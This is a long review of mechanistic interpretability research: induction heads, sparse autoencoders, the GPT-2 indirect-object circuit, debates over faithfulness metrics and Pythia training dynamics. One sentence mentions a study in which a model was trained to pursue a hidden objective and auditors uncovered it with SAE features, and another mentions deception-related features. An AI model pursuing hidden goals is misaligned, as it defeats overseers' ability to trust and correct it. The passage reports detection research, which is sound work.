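Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested this second ability directly in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, comparing induction heads with function-vector heads, which other researchers had discovered in 2023. On prompts that list pairs of opposites, such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short", the average output of function-vector heads acts as a compact code for the task. If a researcher adds this output to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples, the model will often give opposites.

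One study of 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, compared the 2% of heads that scored highest as induction heads with the 2% that scored highest as function vector heads. The two groups didn't overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. But heads that scored high on one measure also tended to score fairly high on the other. This can make ablation results misleading, because removing the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors.

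To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed each kind while keeping the top heads of the other. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, whereas removing function-vector heads reduced it greatly. In the smallest model, removing either kind had similar effects. By contrast, on Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew.

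The two papers differ mostly in what they measure. Induction heads help models exploit repetition in long texts, but they don't seem to be the main way larger models learn a task from examples. A researcher who studied only the smallest models would have missed this.

Induction heads may still matter for how function-vector heads develop. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around training step 1,000 of 143,000, when accuracy on the example-based tasks also began to improve. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of them had started as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suspect that learning induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether these heads instead do several tasks at once, so that their induction scores fall as they take on others.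 Preventing induction heads from forming during training would be a better test, but they leave that to future work.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a different limitation, which is that the original circuit copies one token at a time. Many words consist of several tokens ("waxwing", for example, might be split into "w", "ax" and "wing"), and a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. To find heads that copy whole words, they patched each head's output from a prompt with a repeated word into a prompt without the repetition. They checked whether this raised the probability of the word's *second* token, which the model would need only after producing the first.

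Heads that did this attended to the end of the earlier word, whereas ordinary induction heads attended to the next token. Feucht and colleagues call them concept induction heads. They removed each kind in four models with roughly seven to eight billion parameters and asked the models to continue lists of words:

| Heads removed | Copying random tokens | Copying English words | Translation, synonyms, antonyms |
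|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction heads | Fails | Still works | Still work |
| Concept induction heads | Still works | Still works | Get much worse |

The table describes Llama 2. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 behaved similarly, but the effect of removing token induction heads was less clear in Pythia. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token induction heads from Llama 2 and asked it to copy a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression that did the same thing.

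The standard test for induction heads uses repeated random tokens, which contain no words or meanings to copy. It finds heads that *can* copy token by token, but it reveals little about what else they do in ordinary text, and it can miss heads that copy only meaningful units. Researchers found a real circuit in two-layer models that recurs in much larger ones, but they overestimated how much it explains.

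### Sparse autoencoders began on a one-layer model

Elhage and colleagues had avoided MLPs, but in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with an MLP of 512 neurons. Many of these neurons were polysemantic. One, for example, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers believed superposition was the cause, so they trained sparse autoencoders to recover the separate features.

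A small model suited this purpose because the researchers could train autoencoders for it many times, with different settings, without using much compute. It also made the results easier to check. The MLP's output in a one-layer model goes almost straight to the logits, so the researchers could calculate which tokens each feature promoted. In a deeper model, later layers can change a feature's effect.

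The autoencoder takes the vector *x* of 512 neuron activations, converts it to a longer list of feature strengths *f*, and uses these to rebuild the original:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. Training minimises the average of

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

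The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most strengths to zero. λ controls the balance between the two terms. Each direction must have length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the second penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long.

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, each on 8 billion activation vectors. They focused on one with 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons. They excluded 168 of these features because they never became active on 100 million examples, and another 292 because they were so rarely active.

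One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron behaved like the feature. A second transformer, trained from a different random starting point, had a feature whose activations correlated with the first one's at 0.91.

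To find out whether such features were typical, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, looking at weak as well as strong activations. Out of a maximum of 14, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which meant that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. One rater's judgement is limited evidence, but the gap is very large. In a separate test, Anthropic's language model Claude used short descriptions of features and neurons to guess which tokens they promoted. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

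Replacing the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to lowering the loss, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. These figures are less impressive than they sound. Bricken and colleagues expected the remaining loss to depend on a long tail of rare features, and said that removing the MLP might be too easy a baseline to beat.

As a control, they also shuffled the transformer's weights at random and trained an autoencoder on the result. When Claude used descriptions of features to predict their activations, the shuffled model's features got a higher median score than the real model's. Many of the shuffled model's features responded to just one token, which is easy to describe but shows nothing about what a model has learned. The real model's features did better in Jermyn's ratings and the test of promoted tokens, so the original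 result still holds. But the control showed that a dictionary can score well on an automatic measure of interpretability without being useful.

Neel Nanda repeated the main experiment on a public one-layer model and found that many features were interpretable. But more than half of the features were almost never active, and nearly all of these detected the same direction, which Nanda couldn't interpret.

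### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues warned that studying larger models this way would take a lot of compute. For an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary 100 times as large would need about 20 billion parameters, and training it might take more compute than training the model itself.

Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. The researchers trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model's residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer. Many features were far more abstract than those of the one-layer model. They responded to the same idea in different languages, and some also responded to images. When the researchers greatly strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began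 to describe itself as the bridge.

They also found features related to deception, sycophancy, biological weapons and security flaws in code. They cautioned against reading much into these features, since a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie. The dictionaries were incomplete, and larger ones contained a higher share of features that were never active.

Sparse autoencoders scaled from a toy-sized language model to a commercial one in less than a year. It was still unclear whether their features were good enough for researchers to do anything with them that they couldn't do with simpler methods.

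### What the autoencoders were good for

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, published discouraging results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in March 2025. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training examples. Linear probes on the model's activations worked almost perfectly, but probes that used a small number of SAE features did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. The team decided to put much less effort into improving SAEs.

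In December 2025, DeepMind's researchers concluded that they had tracked the wrong measures in this work. They and others had competed to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. Autoencoders kept improving on both measures, but this didn't show whether they had become more useful for any practical task. Bricken and colleagues had anticipated the problem in 2023, when they wrote that they had found no satisfactory measure of whether an autoencoder was working. On a one-layer model, they could instead inspect features by hand and check their effects on the output, which is much harder with millions of features in the middle of a deep network.

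The harmful-intent task also favoured linear probes, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. An autoencoder needs neither a known target nor labels, so its best uses have been exploratory. DeepMind's team found that SAE features quickly exposed misleading patterns in its own training data. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and investigators used SAE features, among other tools, to discover it. Researchers used a related kind of learned dictionary to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. In each case, the features gave researchers hypotheses they could test in other ways.

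## GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification circuit

Anthropic's researchers designed their one- and two-layer models to be easy to study. GPT-2 small, released in 2019, is an ordinary language model trained on real text, with MLPs and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Its weights are public, and it is small enough to run in a free online notebook, so a researcher with no budget can remove each of its 144 heads in turn and see how the model's behavior changes.

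Early work on GPT-2 small gave later researchers a reason to use it too. *IBCircuit* (2026) tests a new circuit-finding method on GPT-2, using two tasks from earlier work so that the results are comparable. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit with six such methods, uses GPT-2 small because it contains the best-known circuit in any language model and is small enough for all six methods to fit in memory.

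### Mary, John and the drink

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated sentences from 15 templates, filled with common first names, places and objects that were each a single token.

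Their main measure was the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one:

$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, because many other words could come next. The logit difference compares only the two names. The model scores lower under stricter scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, reports an accuracy of 79.7%.

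A person could solve the task by listing the names so far (Mary, John, John), crossing out any that occur twice and saying the one that is left. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 small does roughly this.

### Path patching

A head can affect the output directly, or indirectly by changing what later heads do. Ordinary activation patching measures the two effects together. Wang and colleagues separated them with a method they called path patching:

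1. Run the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Save the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the head under test its output from the unrelated sentence. Hold all the other heads at their original outputs.
3. Record what now arrives at the component of interest, which could be the final residual stream or a later head's query.
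4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only what that component receives, and measure the logit difference.

If the logit difference falls, the path from the head to that component helps the model choose the right name. Wang and colleagues started at the output, found the heads that affected it directly, then looked for the heads that affected those, and so on back to the input.

### What the 26 heads do

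The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. In the usual notation, 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from zero.

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that "John" came just before |
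| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and also signal the repeat |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Pick up the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | Lower the scores of the names they attend to |
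| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Compensate when the name movers are missing |

The name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name, and they also copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues calculated what these heads would write if they attended fully to a given name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

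The name movers would attend to "John" as well if the S-inhibition heads didn't change their queries. To find out what the S-inhibition heads tell them, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Some alterations swapped the positions of the names, some changed which name was repeated, and some did both. A simple sum predicted the results well:

$$\Delta \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{tok}}$$

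Here $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the signal points to the original position of "John" and −1 if it points to the original position of "Mary". The value of $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, −1 for the other name and 0 for an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model now predicted "John" over "Mary" almost as strongly as it had predicted "Mary" over "John". The signal therefore mostly encodes a position in the sentence. This position seems to be relative, since adding text before the sentence made no difference.

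At the second "John", an induction head would normally predict "went", the word that followed the first "John". In this circuit, later heads instead use its output to detect that the name has occurred before and to help locate the earlier occurrence. Testing heads 5.5 and 6.9 on random tokens correctly identifies them as induction heads, but doesn't reveal this use.

Wang and colleagues could not fully explain the two negative heads, which work against the right answer. They suggested that these heads stop the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

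### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues first tested faithfulness, meaning whether the circuit can do the task by itself. They kept the output of each of the 26 heads only at the position where it acts in the circuit, and replaced every other head output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging keeps what those sentences have in common, such as that a name is due, and removes what varies, such as which name. The remaining circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46.

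These head-position pairs make up 1.1% of all such pairs, though they involve 18% of the heads. The test also left the MLPs running. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them reversed the model's preference, so the circuit does not fully explain the computation.

Completeness is a harder test. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should do the same damage. For any set of heads *K*, the gap

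$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

should be small, where *F* is the average logit difference, *C* the circuit and *M* the full model. There are 67 million possible sets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But when they searched for bad cases by adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the full model's logit difference. The sets responsible mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

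The third test, minimality, requires every head to affect the result, at least when certain other heads are absent. All 26 passed, but the weakest backup heads changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative or backup heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, which made it more faithful than the full circuit, but even removing heads at random showed that it was incomplete. A circuit can evidently score well on faithfulness while leaving out half the explanation.

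They then used the circuit to predict a mistake. Since the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Inserting "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses increased how often the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23%. Inserting an extra mention of "John" instead caused no such problem. The prediction succeeded, though Wang and colleagues admitted that people could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

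### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Four of the eight backup heads already behaved much like name movers before the removal, but the rest did not, and one of the negative heads began to help. The cause may be dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

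Backup heads are a problem for ablation in general, because a researcher who judged the name movers only by removing them would conclude that they hardly mattered. Path patching partly avoids this by holding the other heads fixed while measuring a head's direct effect, so they can't compensate. But it can't reveal the backups either. Wang and colleagues found them only by removing the name movers first and then repeating the search.

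### Greater-than, and automating the search

The name task mostly involves moving information between positions, which is what attention heads do. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies a task that also needs some calculation. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should predict a number above 32. On average, the total probability it gave to valid years was 81.7 percentage points higher than the total it gave to invalid ones.

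Using path patching, researchers found that attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, where four late MLPs raise the scores of later years. They tested this by running the rest of the model on sentences whose start year ended in 01, which makes almost any answer valid. The circuit still scored 72.7%. When they gave only the circuit the altered sentences, the score fell to −36.6%. Two of the seven heads in this circuit, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the name circuit, but otherwise the two circuits have little in common.

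Both teams traced their circuits largely by hand, deciding at each step which head to examine next. This is slow because GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. In 2023, Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the name circuit, and his colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders describe the method in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). ACDC starts at the output and works backwards through the connections between components, replacing the activations passing along each one with those from an altered prompt. If the output barely changes, ACDC drops the connection. A threshold determines how much change counts, and therefore how large the circuit will be. The result is a diagram of the connections that matter, but a person still has to work out what they do.

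### How much depends on the measurement?

Miller and colleagues found that the 87% score for the name circuit depended heavily on how Wang and colleagues had measured it. The score fell when they replaced the other heads' outputs with activations from a single altered sentence instead of an average, and also when they replaced the outputs at every position. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by removing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues removed connections instead, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name by a wider margin than the full model did.

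The circuit also scored higher on sentences that begin "When John and Mary" than on those that begin "When Mary and John", with John giving the drink in both. The score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged across sentences before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives a score of 100%, while dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower figure in practice as well.

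The circuit reproduces the model's average behaviour much better than its behaviour on individual sentences. Across sentences, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent.

Miller and colleagues themselves give a good reply to part of this criticism, which is that different ablations test different things. Setting outputs outside the circuit to zero removes even the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include whatever produces that information. Replacing those outputs with averages preserves the information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Wang and colleagues chose averages because zero is an arbitrary value and gave noisy results.

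Miller and colleagues showed this in tiny transformers whose algorithm was known because a program had written it into their weights. ACDC recovered the correct circuit perfectly when they used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to run ACDC. It had seemed to miss part of the circuit because the version treated as correct included connections that matter only when ablation sets activations to zero, whereas ACDC uses activations from altered prompts.

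The variation between sentences remains whichever method researchers choose, so they should report it as well as the average. I would not trust the 87% much, but the evidence for the roles of the main heads is stronger because it also includes attention patterns, copying tests and the effects of specific paths.

### The same circuit in a larger GPT-2

Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, which is about three times the size of GPT-2 small, and saw heads that behaved in more complicated ways. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied it in more depth in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* and found all the main parts of the circuit, but the negative head had changed. In GPT-2 medium, it attends only to the second "John" and lowers the score of that name, which improves the model's performance instead of reducing it. It had the largest direct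 effect of any head.

They also tested whether the circuit did anything besides identify indirect objects. In their second task, a prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78%) were the same as in the name task. The main difference was that the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers' attention away from certain words, gave no useful signal. Other heads, called content gatherers, steered the name movers' attention towards the relevant words instead.

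GPT-2 medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to suppress the wrong colours, as they suppress the repeated name in the name task, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads responded as expected from the name circuit. This is some of the best evidence that the circuit is a general mechanism for choosing between options in a text. It is weaker evidence that findings carry over between models, because GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium belong to the same family. Researchers later followed circuits for similar tasks through the training of Pythia models.

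### Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made a much larger jump in model size. They worked at Google DeepMind and had access to its model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the right answer to the letter beside it. Versions with one and seven billion parameters chose the right letter about as often as random guessing would, while the largest chose it 68% of the time.

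The tools from small models worked. A set of 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the right letter. When the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer. The most interesting heads attended to the correct letter and copied it, much as name movers copy a name. Content gatherers gave them information about the right answer. Merullo and colleagues took the term "content gatherer" from this study, so a finding from a large model helped to explain a smaller one.

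Establishing what the heads responded to was harder. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the relevant part of each head's queries and keys to three dimensions without loss of performance, and guessed that these represented "the *n*th item in a list". If so, the heads should work with any labels. With random letters in place of A, B, C and D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the effect, and with numbers they seemed to contribute nothing. The explanation was partly right, but it would have misled anyone who relied on it for unfamiliar prompts. The researchers also traced mainly the last part of the circuit, and they suspected that backup behaviour had distorted some of their results.

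### A benchmark across four models

These studies used different tasks and measurements, which makes them difficult to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tested circuit-finding methods on GPT-2 small and three newer models. They dealt with part of Miller and colleagues' criticism by fixing the altered version of every prompt in advance. They defined faithfulness as

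$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is a logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Instead of judging one circuit, they measured *f* for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and calculated how far it was from 1 on average. A score of 0 is best. These are the results for the name task:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
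|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow | Too slow |
| Estimating all effects from gradients | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| The same estimate, made in several steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The three real methods were almost tied on GPT-2 small but far apart on Qwen. The method that did best on GPT-2 small did worst on Qwen, perhaps partly because its long running time forced Mueller and colleagues to use fewer examples. Someone who chose a method by its results on GPT-2 small could easily have chosen the wrong one for Qwen. The stepwise estimate clearly did carry over, performing well on all four models.

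The scores don't show whether the four models use the same algorithm. Researchers would have to find the name movers and S-inhibition heads in the newer models to determine that, and Mueller and colleagues left this to others. They did examine the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small more closely, and found that three of them mainly carried the position of the repeated name and the fourth its identity.

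GPT-2 small is limited by its age as well as its size. It was usable for only one of the benchmark's four tasks. It answered 6% of some very easy multiple-choice questions correctly and almost none of the arithmetic questions. Qwen, with only half a billion parameters, answered all of those multiple-choice questions correctly. This fits a suggestion by Lieberum and colleagues that smaller models had failed at multiple choice because such questions were rare in their training data, not because the task was too hard.

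Researchers have since used the benchmark to compare methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

### From heads to features

All of these circuits consist mainly of whole attention heads and MLPs, each of which may do many unrelated things in other contexts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used features as the units instead. Researchers used their attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

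They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but is trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these features produces a replacement model. The best replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest predictions.

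That is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt the researchers add a correction for whatever the features miss. They also fix the attention patterns at their original values. The influence of one feature on another is then a simple product,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the first feature is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. A graph of these influences can have millions of connections. Removing the least important features cuts their number by about a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but the result can still have tens of thousands of connections.

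Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the test model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each promotes features for saying the word's first letter, and these together promote "DAG". A diagram of attention heads could show that information moved from those words to the end of the prompt, but not that it was about first letters. Because the replacement model could reach the right answer by a different mechanism from the original model, Ameisen and colleagues also changed features in the original model and found that the effects mostly matched the graph.

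Training the transcoder takes a lot of compute, although researchers can then reuse it for any prompt. Others have since built circuits from individual neurons without a transcoder. A graph also describes a single prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues' circuit covers a whole family of sentences. The biggest limitation is that the attention patterns are fixed, so the graph shows what information the heads move but not why they attend where they do. For the sentence about Mary and John, it could trace "Mary" to the output, but it would leave out how the S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John".

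## The Pythia suite

GPT-2 small came out only as a finished model. Researchers could find the name circuit in it, but they couldn't see when in training the circuit formed or what text the model had been trained on by then. Biderman and colleagues designed Pythia so that researchers could answer such questions.

### One recipe, eight sizes

All eight Pythia models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text in the same order. A full training run takes 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. Each model has 154 checkpoints, or saved copies of its weights: one from before training, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest from every 1,000th step. The other suites that Biderman and colleagues compared had between 1 and 30 checkpoints.

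The suite also includes a second set of eight models, trained on a version of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. That version has only 207 billion tokens, so these models trained on about half of it twice.

Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance. They used the same batch size for every model, although it was four to eight times the usual size for small models. When they found minor differences in how they had trained the different model sizes in their first release, such as in how the learning rate declined, they retrained every model. Training one model of each size took about 136,000 GPU-hours, and they trained two such sets twice, which took four times as long. The models still performed about as well as others of the same size.

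Checkpoints let researchers run the same test on a model at many points in training and see when a mechanism forms. Repeating the test across the suite shows whether the mechanism forms at every size. Few other differences between the models complicate this comparison, but one is that the one-billion-parameter model has 16 layers, while the models just above and below it in size have 24. Biderman and colleagues also released a tool that reconstructs every training batch, so researchers can look up exactly what data a model had been trained on before the mechanism appeared.

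Researchers can also change a model's training data. Biderman and colleagues restarted four models from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and finished the training again. Nothing else changed, so any difference had to come from the pronouns. On a test of which pronoun goes with which occupation, the models gave fewer stereotyped answers, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites.

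In a second experiment, the passages that the largest model memorised were spread evenly through the training data. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the model could reproduce 32 tokens exactly when given the 32 before them. Several of them had expected models to memorise more of the text from late in training.

In the third case study, Biderman and colleagues gave the models multiplication problems with four solved examples in the prompt, and compared accuracy on the most common and least common tenths of the numbers in the training data. In the largest model, the gap grew from 13 percentage points at step 13,000 to 76 at the end of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, it grew from 3 to 9. Small models rarely got the answers right however common the numbers were, so someone who studied only those models would have missed the effect.

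### Ten runs of the same model

The original suite has one training run per size and dataset, so researchers can't use it to tell how much of a result is due to chance. Biderman and colleagues considered repeating the runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting weights and the order of its data. They estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million and decided against it.

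van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did this for the small models only. They added nine seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which came to 45 new runs and about 7,000 checkpoints. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the data order. EleutherAI has also released versions of the 160-million-parameter model in which only the starting weights differ, so researchers can separate the two effects.

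Training was mostly stable. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds in all but two of the 50 runs. Both exceptions were models with 410 million parameters, and both had spikes in their training loss. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes for seven properties of language, such as parts of speech and sentiment. The probes' scores rose and levelled off at similar times in models of different sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes.

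Two runs with nearly the same accuracy could still disagree on many individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and runs of the same size finished at about 0.5 on two sets of science questions. Such disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants to explain a particular answer by studying one run.

The runs also showed that a small model's last checkpoint isn't always its best. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy fell in every model below 410 million parameters, most of all in the smallest. Earlier researchers had attributed this kind of decline to a residual stream with too few dimensions for the vocabulary. If that is right, a finding from late in a very small model's training may not apply to larger models.

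Van der Wal and colleagues then tried to predict which runs would go wrong. They summarised each checkpoint with statistics of its weights, such as their average size and variance, and sorted the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order, while the two bad runs went back to earlier ones and left the usual path long before their accuracy dropped. States defined on models with as few as 31 million parameters explained 97% of the variation in final performance among the ten larger runs. Two extreme cases among the ten inflate that figure, since a method that only spots those two will score well. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to work, which is too late to save much training.

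The extra seeds also help researchers study mechanisms. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) used them to check whether one type of attention head appears at the same time and place in every run.

### Circuits over the course of training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used the checkpoints to follow four circuits through training. Two of the circuits complete sentences already studied in GPT-2 small, the one about Mary and John and the one about the war that began in 1732. The other two choose "he" or "she" for a person named earlier and make a verb agree with its subject.

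Tigges and colleagues estimated the effect of each connection from gradients, because testing every connection separately at every checkpoint would have taken too long. They then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They found circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but for the two largest models they tested only behaviour. The experiments ran over two months on eight GPUs, with an estimated utilisation of about a quarter.

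The heads involved in the two GPT-2 tasks appeared early, and at similar points in models of different sizes:

| Type of head | What it does | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Predicts the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one | Soon after 2 billion tokens in most models |
| Successor | Raises the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | At about the same time |
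| Name mover | Attends to the right name and copies it | Between 2 and 8 billion tokens |
| Copy suppression | Lowers the score of an earlier word that the model already expects | In the same period, but at varying speeds |

The models learned each task as these heads appeared or just afterwards. Beyond a certain size, more parameters didn't speed up the learning. On the Mary and John task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters improved more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion.

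Individual heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head lost that role towards the end of training, just as a head six layers later took it up. Performance barely changed. Someone who recorded only the heads' positions would have had to redo the list for a later checkpoint.

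Tigges and colleagues wanted to know whether the algorithm changed along with the heads. They divided the name circuit into three steps. Induction and duplicate-token heads inform the S-inhibition heads, these steer the name movers, and the name movers and copy-suppression heads change the scores of the names. At each step, they calculated how much of the total effect came from heads with a known role:

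$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{h \,\in\, \text{known}} |\Delta_h|}{\sum_{h \,\in\, \text{all}} |\Delta_h|}$$

Here $\Delta_h$ is how much the logit difference changes when path patching replaces what head *h* contributes to that step. If the model had switched to another method, at least one share should have dropped.

The shares of the effect that came from classified heads were generally above 50% at every step and above 70% at the last one. They stayed level even as the individual heads changed, and this held in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the algorithm persists, but a share of 50% leaves half of the effect to unclassified heads, so a second mechanism could be operating alongside the known one.

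The circuit also differs a little between models. The 160-million-parameter model doesn't use duplicate-token heads, although the larger ones do. Copy-suppression heads help every Pythia model choose the right name, as the negative head does in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, such heads favour the wrong name. Larger models generally have circuits with more components, so the same algorithm can be harder to trace in them. The correlation between model size and circuit size is 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

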